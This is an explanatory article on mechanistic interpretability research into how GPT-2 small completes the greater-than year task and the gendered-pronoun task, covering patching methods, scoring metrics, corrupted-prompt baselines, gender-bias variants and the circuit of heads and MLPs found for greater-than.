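# The greater-than and gendered-pronoun tasks: how small transformers compare years and choose "he" or "she"

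## The two tasks and the model they are run on

In the greater-than and gendered-pronoun tasks, researchers give small language models short, unfinished sentences to study what happens inside the models. An example of a greater-than (GT) prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two digits above 32 would complete sensibly. An example of a gendered-pronoun (GP) prompt is "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where "he" is the continuation that conventionally fits the name. Most of this work uses GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

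OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody taught it to compare numbers or gave it a list of boys' and girls' names. The model completes the first prompt well only if the start year limits the end year it predicts, and the second only if "Dave" affects its choice of pronoun. Each prompt tests one small ability that the model acquired from ordinary text, and good answers are easy to tell from bad ones, so it is practical to study which parts of the network produce the answer, and how.

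### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Common strings have their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. The year 1732 is split into "17" and "32", so the prompt can stop after "17" and leave the model to finish the year with one more token. But 1700 is a single token, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had to work around when they introduced the GT task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*

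The model first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. This starts off a running sum at that token's position, which researchers call the residual stream. Twelve layers follow. In each layer, 12 attention heads and then one feed-forward block, the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), compute something from the current sum and add the result back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer passes its results on through it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the same idea as a formula. If y₀ is the embedding and yⱼ the output of the j-th block, then

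yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

so that each block's input is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers number layers and heads from zero. L9H1 is head 1 of layer 9, which some papers write as a9.h1 or 9.1.

After the last layer the model normalises the sum at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix. The product is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits z into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

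pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The total is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their logits. If the logit of "he" exceeds that of "she" by 2, "he" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the logits of the other tokens. Researchers usually score GP by this kind of logit difference. GT has many right answers, so they instead add up the probabilities of the valid years and of the invalid years.

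Only heads move information between positions, and any account of the two tasks depends on this difference between heads and MLPs. A head assigns weights to its own position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of information from their residual streams, and adds it to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head draws on can be separated from what it carries over from them. An MLP transforms the sum at one position and adds the result at that same position.

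The GT prompt splits into 12 tokens. The start year's "32" is the eighth, and the model makes its prediction at the twelfth, the final "17". The GP prompt splits into ten, with "Dave" second and the "'t" of "isn't" last. Without heads, GPT-2 small would give exactly the same output for a war that began in 1732 as for one that began in 1798, since both prompts end in "17", and the same output for Dave as for Amy. So at least one head must move the start year, or something computed from it, to the final position, and at least one must move something about the name. The MLPs near the end of the network can only use information that has reached that position. This follows from the architecture, but experiments are needed to determine which heads move the information, exactly what they move, and how much the MLPs then add.

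### Circuits and activation patching

We can represent the whole model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later component's input. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim is enough to produce a given behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define it as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task, while *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does not require it to be minimal. This difference matters when comparing the sizes of circuits from different papers, because a larger circuit may include parts that the task does not need.

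To test whether a subgraph suffices, researchers replace the outputs of the rest of the model. The crude method sets them to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier one's usual output as a constant background, so zeroing it can disrupt much more than the information of interest. Most work on GT and GP therefore substitutes outputs that the model produced on a slightly different sentence, called the corrupted prompt.

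A pair of sentences from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* makes a convenient small example. After "The keys on the cabinet" the model should favour "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should favour "is". A researcher who suspects that a certain head carries the information "plural" can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
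2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" and save the output of the suspected head.
3. Run the first sentence again, but put the saved output in place of the one the head would have produced.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one.

This swap is called activation patching. If the difference shrinks or changes sign, the head carried something the model used to choose the verb. If the difference stays the same, the head either carried nothing relevant or carried something that other components also supplied. Some researchers instead restore an original output during a corrupted run and check whether the right answer comes back.

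The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. "Keys" and "key" differ in number and little else. A head that detects whether the sentence has a subject would give much the same output on both, so patching it would show no effect, even though the model could not choose a verb without it. For GT, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. The corrupted sentence still contains a war, a century and a year, but nearly every end year is now acceptable, so the patch removes the particular lower limit.

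Before interventions, researchers could inspect which tokens a head attends to, or train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the activations. Both methods yield correlations. For example, a probe might recover the start year perfectly from the residual stream at the position of "32" simply because the embedding of "32" went into that stream at the start. This wouldn't show whether any later component uses the year. Hanna and colleagues prefer interventions because probes can extract information that is irrelevant to what the model does. In an intervention, researchers change the information and then check the output, so a positive result is evidence that the model uses it.

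However, replacing the output of one head also changes the input of everything downstream of it, and the plain version of the method cannot separate the head's own effect from these knock-on effects. Path patching, a refinement that confines the change to chosen routes, addresses this. Another complication appeared in indirect object identification (IOI), the usual companion task to GT and GP, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of those heads copied the name to the output only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally do so. If disabling a component changes little, then, a substitute that was idle in the intact model may have taken over.

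### Where the tasks come from

The greater-than task comes from a more established source than the gendered-pronoun task. Hanna and colleagues published it at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under the name "year-span prediction". Earlier studies of mathematics in language models had mostly measured what the models could do. Those that looked inside had mostly used models trained specifically on arithmetic, which may work differently from models that learned mathematics from general text. Hanna and colleagues wanted a causal account of how a model trained on general text does mathematics. Because GPT-2 small is poor at mathematics, they looked for a comparison that occurs naturally in prose and chose start and end dates.

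The GP task began as a weekend project by Mathwin and Corlouer (2023), *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*. They entered it in a hackathon on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They used a program by Arthur Conmy that searches for circuits automatically. The entry came first in the mechanistic interpretability category, based on seven ratings, and one judge called it "solid work, well executed". When asked whether anyone on the team wanted to work towards publishing it later, they answered "Maybe". The results were preliminary, as the title indicates, and the project's standing in the later literature is due more to its convenient prompts than to the strength of those results.

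In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues tested a new method of finding circuits on both tasks, which they labelled GT and GP, and on two versions of IOI. (They credit the hackathon project to "Athwin et al.", a misspelling of Mathwin.) Method papers were still using both tasks in November 2026, when *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) included them among twelve tasks for another circuit search method.

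Zhang and colleagues later use the label GP for a different kind of sentence, such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", and they relate the task to earlier research on pronouns and gender bias without citing the hackathon. In both versions the model must choose the pronoun that fits a name, but the pronoun in a question tag such as "isn't he" has to refer back to the subject, whereas "said that" can introduce almost anything. Two papers that each report a "GP circuit" may therefore describe somewhat different behaviours. Zhang and colleagues also have a separate task, GB for "gender bias", which puts an occupation in place of the name, as in "The photographer wished that". Without a conventionally male or female name in the prompt, only a stereotype can favour "he" or "she". Findings about these occupation prompts therefore bear directly on bias, while findings about names such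 as Dave and Ronald bear on it indirectly at most.

### Why researchers still use a model from 2019

GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards and long obsolete as a product. Part of its appeal is that it takes little compute to study. A thorough search patches one component or edge at a time, rerunning the model over many prompts for each, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, and consider an edge-by-edge search at that scale prohibitive. They did run their own faster method on it, but on a task with Boolean expressions, not on GT or GP.

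GPT-2 small is also attractive because people have already studied it closely. A new search method has to be tested on a case where something like the right answer is known. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, validates its algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small because researchers first established the IOI circuit there, and because it is the only scale at which all six algorithms fit comfortably. Each new paper on GPT-2 small gives later papers more to compare with, which encourages further work on the same model.

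GPT-2 small is not necessarily a good stand-in for current large models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six models and concludes that attention design shapes circuits more reliably than parameter count does. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their parameters, the circuits shrank to one or two heads. In models of comparable size with ordinary multi-head attention, which GPT-2 uses, the circuits were diffuse and changed with the input. If that holds generally, a GPT-2 circuit may differ in kind, not just in size, from its counterpart in a newer model. Researchers studying gender in larger models have to search those models directly, as *GKnow* (2026) does with Llama and Olmo models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

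Models with the same architecture may not use the same circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines IOI in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that a Stanford group trained identically except for the random seed. At the stricter of the study's two thresholds, the smallest sufficient set contained two heads in some of the five models and three in others. OpenAI's model needed four, but that count covers only a preselected pool of heads, and OpenAI used different training data. The comparison among the five is cleaner because only the seed varied, and it shows that chance alone can change the size of the circuit. So when a paper names L9H1 as part of the GT circuit, the finding applies to one particular set of weights, and a GPT-2 small trained from another seed might do the same task with other heads.

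## How the prompts are built and scored

A finding about a circuit depends on the prompts as well as the weights. To study GT or GP, researchers need a sentence template, a corrupted version of each sentence, and a formula that reduces the model's output to one number. Later papers changed all three but kept the task names, so two "greater-than" scores are not always comparable.

### The greater-than prompts

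Hanna and colleagues generated their prompts from a single template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the first two digits of both years and YY is the last two digits of the start year. They took 120 nouns for things that can have a duration from FrameNet, a lexical database of English. The list includes "dynasty", "pilgrimage", "marriage", "coma" and "warfare", but not "war", so the template can't produce the example sentence about a war that they and several later papers use.

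Hanna and colleagues drew XX from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98, largely because of how the tokenizer handles years. GPT-2 has single tokens for twentieth-century years and multiples of 100, so it never normally splits 1700 into "17" and "00". The model could still predict "00" after a prompt ending in "17", but that split would never have occurred in training. A low probability on "00" might then reflect the tokenizer rather than the start year, so they removed every single-token year from the pool of start years. They also removed the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer in the usual tokenized form.

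The corrupted prompt replaces YY with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". It is the same length as the original and differs in one token, so the activations of the two line up position by position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the search program that the hackathon team used for GP, describes the 01 sentences as having no bias against particular two-digit completions, which is nearly right as a matter of logic.

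But 01 is still a start year, and the model probably responds to it by favouring the first years of the century. If so, the same patch does much more damage to some prompts than to others. When the true start year is 90, those years are all wrong answers, so the score should fall sharply. When it is 05, most of those years are right anyway, so the score may hardly move. Hanna and colleagues also noticed that one of the heads they examined attends rather weakly to the start year when it is 01, so the patch can change how strongly a head draws on that position as well as which year is represented there.

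### Scoring a range of years

Writing p(y) for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year y, Hanna and colleagues define two scores:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over all y > YY, minus Σ p(y) over all y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both scores range from −1 to 1. The start year counts as a wrong answer. Neither sum includes tokens that are not two-digit years, so any probability the model gives them lowers the highest probability difference it can reach.

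A model can get a high probability difference on early start years without comparing years at all. Suppose a model ignored the start year and gave each of the hundred tokens from 00 to 99 a probability of 1%. For a start year of 10, there are 89 valid and 11 invalid years, so this model would score 78%. For a start year of 90, it would score −82%. Its average over all start years from 02 to 98 would be −2%. The average score is therefore informative only if the prompts cover the whole century.

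A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference for every start year without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, to detect this. It subtracts the probability of the year just before the start year from the probability of the year just after it, so this model would score zero for nearly every start year.

### What GPT-2 small predicts

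Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts, for which they describe a slightly wider pool of 768 usable years between 1000 and 1899. The probability difference averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Since the total probabilities of the valid and invalid years can't add up to more than 100%, the valid years must have received between 81.7% and about 90.9% on average, and the invalid years at most about 9.2%.

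The model's most likely continuation was valid in every case, so its accuracy by the usual measure is 100%. Of its top five continuations, 98.6% were valid. Accuracy is a poor metric for patching experiments because it would stay at 100% until a patch made an invalid year the most likely continuation. The probability difference responds to much smaller changes.

The average cutoff sharpness was 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. This measure compares just two years, so a value far below 81.7% doesn't necessarily mean the cutoff is weak. If a model spread 85% of its probability evenly over the first 17 valid years, each would get 5%, and even a perfectly clean cutoff would give a sharpness of no more than 5%. The large standard deviation means that the step at the start year varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

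In Hanna and colleagues' plot of the average prediction for each start year, probability is low up to the start year, jumps just after it, and falls again after 15 to 20 years. The greater-than rule doesn't explain the later drop, since 95 exceeds 41 just as 45 does. They suggest that the drop reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages last in the training text. GPT-2 small's output on GT thus seems to combine a lower limit from the prompt with learned information about typical durations. However, the plot averages over all 120 nouns, so it can't show whether the model predicts a shorter span for a coma than for a dynasty, which would directly test that explanation.

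The researchers also tested prompts that stop before the first two digits of the end year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year". Valid continuations, either a suitable century or a complete later year, received 89% of the total probability. So the good results do not depend on including the "17" in the prompt.

Hanna and colleagues also gave GPT-2 small lists of random years from one century, in no order, and let it continue. After short lists, it mostly produced numbers larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers rose as the lists got longer and reached half at about 20 entries. The model therefore tends to produce larger numbers even where nothing in the text requires them, and some of its success on GT may come from this tendency rather than from the words "lasted from".

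### Changing the greater-than score

Bhaskar and colleagues rebuilt the task when they tested their method, Edge Pruning. They used 5 templates, 120 nouns and the years 1100 to 2199, a range that includes the twentieth-century years that Hanna and colleagues had ruled out. They kept 150 prompts for finding circuits, 150 for validation and 12,240 for the final test, because earlier studies had judged circuits on the same examples used to find them. When scoring, they considered only the hundred tokens from 00 to 99. Their formula is

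P(YY + 1 to 99) − P(00 to YY − 1),

which they also call probability difference. The start year appears in neither term.

An invented distribution for a prompt with start year 41 shows how much these choices matter.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 00 to 30 | 0.01 |
| 31 to 39 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.01 |
| 41 | 0.04 |
| 42 | 0.06 |
| 43 to 51 | 0.44 |
| 52 to 99 | 0.33 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

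The probabilities of the valid years, 42 to 99, add up to 0.83. Under the original definition, the invalid years are 00 to 41 and their probabilities add up to 0.07, so the probability difference is 0.83 − 0.07 = 0.76. The cutoff sharpness is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05.

For the Edge Pruning score, the invalid years stop at 40 and their probabilities add up to 0.03, which gives 0.83 − 0.03 = 0.80. If we also rescale the probabilities of the hundred year tokens to sum to one, we divide by 0.90 and get 0.89. The same prediction therefore scores 76% in one paper and 89% in another.

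The start year is the most important year to score in a circuit study, although there is a case for leaving it out. A war can begin and end in 1741, so "41" is a strange but possible answer. The heads in the GT circuit carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and later components must then turn it into a preference for larger years. If a patch disabled the later components and left a model that simply repeated "41", the original formula would give this model −1, the worst possible score. The Edge Pruning formula would give it 0, the same as a model that puts equal probability on earlier and later years. The original formula is therefore better at exposing a circuit that copies the year without comparing it.

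A model that always answers "99" could score well on the plain probability difference, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a narrower version, Probability Difference 10. It is the total probability of the ten years after the start year minus that of the ten years before it. In the invented example this is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, or about 0.53 after rescaling. A model that always answers "99" would score zero for a start year of 41.

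They also changed the corrupted prompt, replacing 01 with a value from another randomly chosen example. This avoids tying every result to one special year, but it can make the score less sensitive to damage. If the true start year is 41 and the substitute is 88, the patch pushes the model towards 89 and above, which are all still correct for 41, so the probability difference might not fall at all. Bhaskar and colleagues had a second measure for this, the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole probability distribution departs from the full model's. It would reflect a shift from the forties to the nineties even when both are valid.

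### Greater-than in models with other tokenizers

The task relies on GPT-2 splitting a year into two halves, which has limited its use with other models. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) covers both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but runs GT only on GPT-2 small because Llama's tokenizer does not fit the set-up. *APP* (2025), which introduces a faster form of path patching, runs GT on the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so completing the end year takes two predictions. A two-digit answer is correct if its first digit is larger than the corresponding digit of the start year, or if those digits are equal and its second digit is larger.

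If the start year is 41, an end year with a first digit of 5 or more is later, and one with a first digit of 3 or less is earlier. The second digit matters only when the first is 4. Qwen2.5 can therefore handle most cases by comparing tens digits, whereas GPT-2 small has to choose among a hundred separate tokens at once. A "greater-than circuit" in one model may not do the same thing as one in the other.

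*APP* also replaces the probabilities with logits, subtracting the logits of the wrong years from those of the correct years. A year with almost no probability then counts as much as a likely one. The drop after 15 to 20 years doesn't lower GPT-2 small's score on the original probability difference, because the lost probability mostly goes to other valid years. In a difference of logits, the low values for distant valid years do lower the score. A circuit that reproduced the cutoff without the learned durations could therefore score higher than the full model.

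### The pronoun prompts

GP is simpler to score because there are only two answers to compare. In prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the correct pronoun is the one conventionally used for the name. *APP* notes that there are exceptions but ignores them for simplicity.

In the original corrupted prompt, Mathwin and Corlouer replaced the name with a neutral description, "That person is a really great friend, isn't". The normal prompt starts with "So" to match the corrupted prompt's length. "So Dave is" and "That person is" both have three tokens, which puts "Dave" and "person" in the same position. Without "So", the corrupted prompt would be one token longer, and every activation after the name would be misaligned between the two prompts. A name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens would also cause misalignment.

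The original set was small, but accounts of its size differ. Conmy and colleagues used 100 examples that they attribute to the hackathon project, while Bhaskar and colleagues state that the project used only 5. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the project's templates and filled them with names from lists of the 1,000 most popular baby names for each sex in the year 2000. This gave them 150 prompts for finding circuits, 150 for validation and 378 for testing. The expected pronoun is therefore based on records of the names parents gave to boys and girls. This is uncontroversial for "Emily", but there is no single right answer for a name such as "Jordan", which parents give to both.

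The usual score, the logit difference, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities. Suppose that after the prompt about Dave the model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.03. The ratio is 20, and the logit difference is ln 20, or about 3.0. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.20, the ratio falls to 2 and the logit difference to about 0.7. "He" is still more likely, but the patch has removed most of the logit difference.

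Suppose another patch reduces "he" to 0.06 and "she" to 0.003, with the rest going to words such as "it" and "that". The model has nearly stopped predicting a gendered pronoun, yet the ratio is still 20 and the logit difference still 3.0. The logit difference is therefore useful if the question is only which gender the model favours, but it can be high even when the model rarely produces either pronoun.

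A logit difference also has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher than the model it came from. This weakness matters more when researchers compare circuits. Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem on IOI, where a partial circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run of an early version of their program. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed measure they tried, since it is zero only when the circuit's predictions match the model's.

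### "That person" or a name of the other gender

One of the hackathon's anonymous judges suggested using a name of the opposite gender in the corrupted prompt instead of "That person". The judge guessed that a good part of the circuit detects that the sentence contains a name and that a pronoun comes next, and that only some further part identifies the name's gender. Because "That person" contains no name, patching in activations from that sentence can disturb the parts that locate a name as well as the parts that respond to its gender, and the score falls in both cases.

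Prompts beginning "So Dave" and "So Amy" both have a name in second position and need a pronoun at the end. A head that only finds the name should behave in much the same way on both, so swapping its output should change little. A component that carries gender should behave differently, and swapping its output should push the model from "he" towards "she". A large effect would therefore be evidence about gender in particular. Replacing "So Dave" with "So Amy" also changes only one word, whereas replacing it with "That person" changes two.

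The objection applies more strongly to finding the name than to predicting a pronoun. The corrupted prompt, "That person is a really great friend, isn't", also needs a pronoun next, so the corrupted run should preserve much of the computation that predicts one. Also, a component that raises "he" and "she" equally has no direct effect on their logit difference.

The choice of baseline also affects the size of the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" leads "she" by 3 for Dave, "she" leads "he" by 3 for Amy, and "he" leads by 1 after "That person". Replacing each name's information with that of "That person" lowers Dave's score by 2 and Amy's by 4, because the model favours "he" when it has no name. Swapping Dave and Amy changes both scores by 6. If the model generally favours one pronoun, using "That person" as the baseline can therefore make the mechanism look stronger for one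 gender than for the other.

But using an opposite-gender name as the baseline hides whatever the two prompts have in common, including the step of finding the name, which is part of how the model gets to the right pronoun. This baseline is suited to isolating the part of the process that depends on gender, while tracing the whole process requires a baseline without a name. Comparing the results from both would show which components help produce the pronoun but don't depend on gender.

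Bhaskar and colleagues corrupted each GP prompt with a value from another random example, which is close to the judge's proposal because the substitute is always a name. But if the draw ignores gender, about half the swaps in a balanced set replace a name with another of the same gender, so the correct pronoun doesn't change. GP therefore has at least three baselines, each likely to single out somewhat different components. Zhang and colleagues cite this kind of sensitivity to the baseline as a reason to avoid corrupted prompts, and they compare paraphrases of the same prompt instead.

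### Names and occupations

Changing the baseline can help isolate gender, but a prompt about Dave still wouldn't test for stereotypes. A model that continues with "he" after "Dave" is following English usage, since people called Dave nearly always go by "he", and a writer who introduces Dave and then asks "isn't she?" will confuse most readers. A model with no stereotypes would still need this association to write ordinary prose, and losing it would make the model worse at English without making it fairer.

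Occupation prompts leave out the conventional cue. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses "The poet was promoted because" as an example. English allows either "he" or "she" after "poet", so neither is wrong. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), who studied GPT-2 small, include gender bias among the undesirable biases that language models learn from training data and can amplify.

Like GP, *EAP-GP* scores the difference between the logits of "he" and "she", but the signs of the two scores have opposite meanings. *EAP-GP* defines the score as the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", and reverses the order for occupations with a male stereotype. A model that follows the stereotype therefore gets a negative score, whereas in GP a positive score means that the model gave the expected pronoun. Both scores leave out "they", which a careful writer might choose for a poet of unknown gender, so a model could put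 most of its probability on "they" and still show a large preference between "he" and "she".

*EAP-GP* uses the corrupted prompt "The man was promoted because", which raises a problem much like the one the hackathon judge saw in GP. "Man" is male by definition, so patching from "man" into "poet" replaces a weak gender association with a definite one. A component that responds to the swap might represent the stereotype about poets or gender of any kind. Replacing "man" with an occupation that has the opposite stereotype to "poet" would make a cleaner contrast, although the effect would probably be smaller and harder to measure.

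Within the model, names and occupations may well differ only in degree, since it learned both associations by counting, in effect, how often words occur together, and has no separate store of facts about what is conventional and what is prejudice. But "bias" is a judgement about the output. The name "Dave" is good evidence about which pronoun a person uses, and people often choose or keep a name with that in mind. An occupation is weaker evidence, and relying on it leads to errors about particular people, such as male nurses, that affect one group more than another.

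The standard GP score measures only whether the pronoun fits the name, so a correct "she" after "Mary" cannot show whether a method separates out social biases in a model's representations. *Beyond Components* (2025) nevertheless uses GP prompts such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" and suggests that they can help show this for its own method. Researchers could use the sentence to test for bias by keeping the name the same and changing the description. If "she" became less likely when Mary was an athlete than when she was a friend, a stereotype about athletes would be a plausible cause.

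A GP circuit might still matter for bias if the components that respond to "Mary" also respond to "nurse". Removing them to reduce the stereotype could then make the model worse at choosing the correct pronoun for Mary. Only experiments that include occupation prompts can show whether the components overlap.

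## How GPT-2 small gets from the start year to a later year

Hanna and colleagues patched one route through the model at a time, working back from the output, to find the components that bring the start year to the last position of a GT prompt and then favour later years.

### Patching one route at a time

Path patching replaces a component's output only where it enters chosen later components, which separates its direct effect on the answer from its indirect effects. Researchers studying IOI introduced the technique, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a general formalism.

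MLP 10 makes a good example because only one layer comes after it. Its output goes straight into the final sum from which the model computes its logits. The heads and the MLP of layer 11 also read that output, and what they add to the sum partly depends on it. Suppose the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the corrupted prompt has 1701 instead. A researcher can patch only the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits as follows:

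1. Run the model on the 1741 prompt and record the probability difference.
2. Run it on the 1701 prompt and save MLP 10's output at the last position.
3. Run the 1741 prompt again, letting layer 11 read MLP 10's ordinary output.
4. In the final sum, replace MLP 10's ordinary output with the saved one.
5. Compute the logits and probabilities, and compare the new probability difference with the old one.

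To patch only the route through MLP 11, the researcher makes the replacement in MLP 11's input instead. MLP 11 then computes a new output, which goes into the final sum along with MLP 10's ordinary output. The layer 11 heads still receive MLP 10's ordinary output.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. It ignores the final normalisation and the heads of layer 11, and covers only how far the logit of "45" exceeds that of "35". With the start year 1741, MLP 10 contributes 3 to this lead, MLP 11 contributes 1 and everything else contributes 1, for a total of 5. With 1701, both years are valid and MLP 10 raises the earlier one's logit slightly more, so it contributes −1. Patching only the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits gives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If MLP 11's contribution falls to 0 when it reads MLP 10's corrupted output, patching only the route through MLP 11 gives 3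 + 0 + 1 = 4. Activation patching makes both changes at once and gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, which doesn't show that most of the loss came from the direct route.

### Working back from the output

At the last position, the final sum consists of the token's embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The embedding belongs to the second "17" and contains nothing about the start year, so Hanna and colleagues could test every possible direct contributor by patching the 156 heads and MLPs one by one. They used 490 prompts, about five for each start year, and measured how much each patch changed the probability difference. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head, L9H1, had the largest direct effects.

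The MLPs can't read the start year from an earlier position, so the researchers looked for components that act through them. They began with MLP 11, because its output can only go to the logits. Patching the paths from other components through MLP 11 showed that it relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.

MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11. To test whether a component feeds MLP 10, they patched both of its routes at once, one through MLP 10 alone and the other through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. Patching only one would have missed part of the effect. The number of routes doubles with each earlier layer. Counting only routes through MLPs, MLP 9 has four to the logits and MLP 8 has eight.

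MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and on L9H1, which can feed it because each layer's heads run before its MLP. MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8: L8H11, L8H8, L7H10, L6H9, L5H5 and L5H1. Many of the circuit's heads also had weaker direct effects on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues included their connections to the logits too.

Accounts of the circuit agree on seven heads, apart from apparent misprints, but differ on an eighth, L6H1. Two figure captions in the paper print L7H11 and L8H10, which seem to be slips for L7H10 and L8H11. The paper's description of the search gives L7H10 and L8H11, as does the circuit diagram on Hanna and colleagues' conference poster, and an appendix to the paper plots the attention of L7H10. The poster also includes L6H1, as does the list of the circuit's heads in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using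 Contextual Decomposition* (2024). But the paper's text leaves L6H1 out, and an appendix treats it as an extra head that the model uses on a different kind of prompt.

Patching components one by one probably understates the importance of the heads. If several heads bring the same year to the last position, the others still supply it when one is corrupted. The search also doesn't show what any component does. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained in different languages, points out that path patching alone only identifies important heads.

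### What the heads and MLPs add

Hanna and colleagues first checked where the circuit's heads attend. At the last position, they attend to the start year, so they could carry information about it to that position. But a head could attend to "41" and carry over only the fact that it is a number or part of a date.

To see what the heads carry, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that they credit to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The model normally applies its output matrix to the complete final sum. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same matrix to something else, in this case the output of a single component. If o is the component's output, a list of 768 numbers, and u(y) is the list that the output matrix holds for the token y, then the score for y is

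o · u(y),

the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A high score means that the component's output, taken alone, raises the logit of y.

Scoring the tokens 00 to 99 this way gives a row of a hundred scores for each start year, and stacking the rows in order of start year makes a grid. A component that raises the start year itself has high scores along the diagonal, while one that raises every later year has high scores throughout the triangle on one side of the diagonal.

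The heads raised the last two digits of the start year. For a war that began in 1741, they raised "41" more than any other token in the vocabulary. "41" would be a wrong answer, but Hanna and colleagues suggest that the heads identify the start year and add it to the residual stream at the last position, where the MLPs can use it.

The MLPs then behave differently from one another. The table shows each MLP's logit-lens pattern and how much performance dropped when Hanna and colleagues patched its direct route to the logits or its indirect routes through later MLPs.

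| Component | Logit-lens pattern | Loss through direct route | Loss through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Diagonal at the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Triangle: raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Triangle: raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not reported | no later MLP |

Unlike the other MLPs in the circuit, MLP 8 produces an output that doesn't favour later years over earlier ones, even though it has one of the larger direct effects in the model. It still belongs in the circuit because, according to the patching results, most of its influence passes through MLPs 9 to 11. It seems to prepare information about the start year for them, but the logit lens can't show in what form. The logit lens translates an output into tokens as if no later component would process it, so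 it is least informative about components that work mainly through others.

MLP 9 influences the answer about equally through its direct effect on the logits and its effect on later MLPs, while MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits directly. Hanna and colleagues conclude that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 compute greater-than together and in steps, because the outputs of all three favour later years and each MLP also receives the outputs of the ones before it. Within MLP 10, the comparison is spread across multiple neurons.

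The losses aren't shares of a total, since the direct losses of MLPs 8, 9 and 10 already add up to 98%, before counting MLP 11 or any indirect route. They can be this large because patching replaces an MLP's output with the one it would give for 1701, which can make years that are too early for the real prompt more likely. The 56% loss for MLP 10 therefore combines the effect of removing its normal output with the harm done by the replacement. Also, probabilities don't change in proportion to logits, so the losses from two patches need not add up to the loss from making both. The figures are most useful for comparing the direct and indirect effects of the same MLP.

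MLP 11 mainly boosts the first 50 or so years after the start year, which looks like a limit on how long an event is likely to last. The model's predictions drop sooner, after 15 to 20 years. MLP 11 could contribute to this earlier drop if it boosts the nearest years most, but not if it boosts all 50 years equally.

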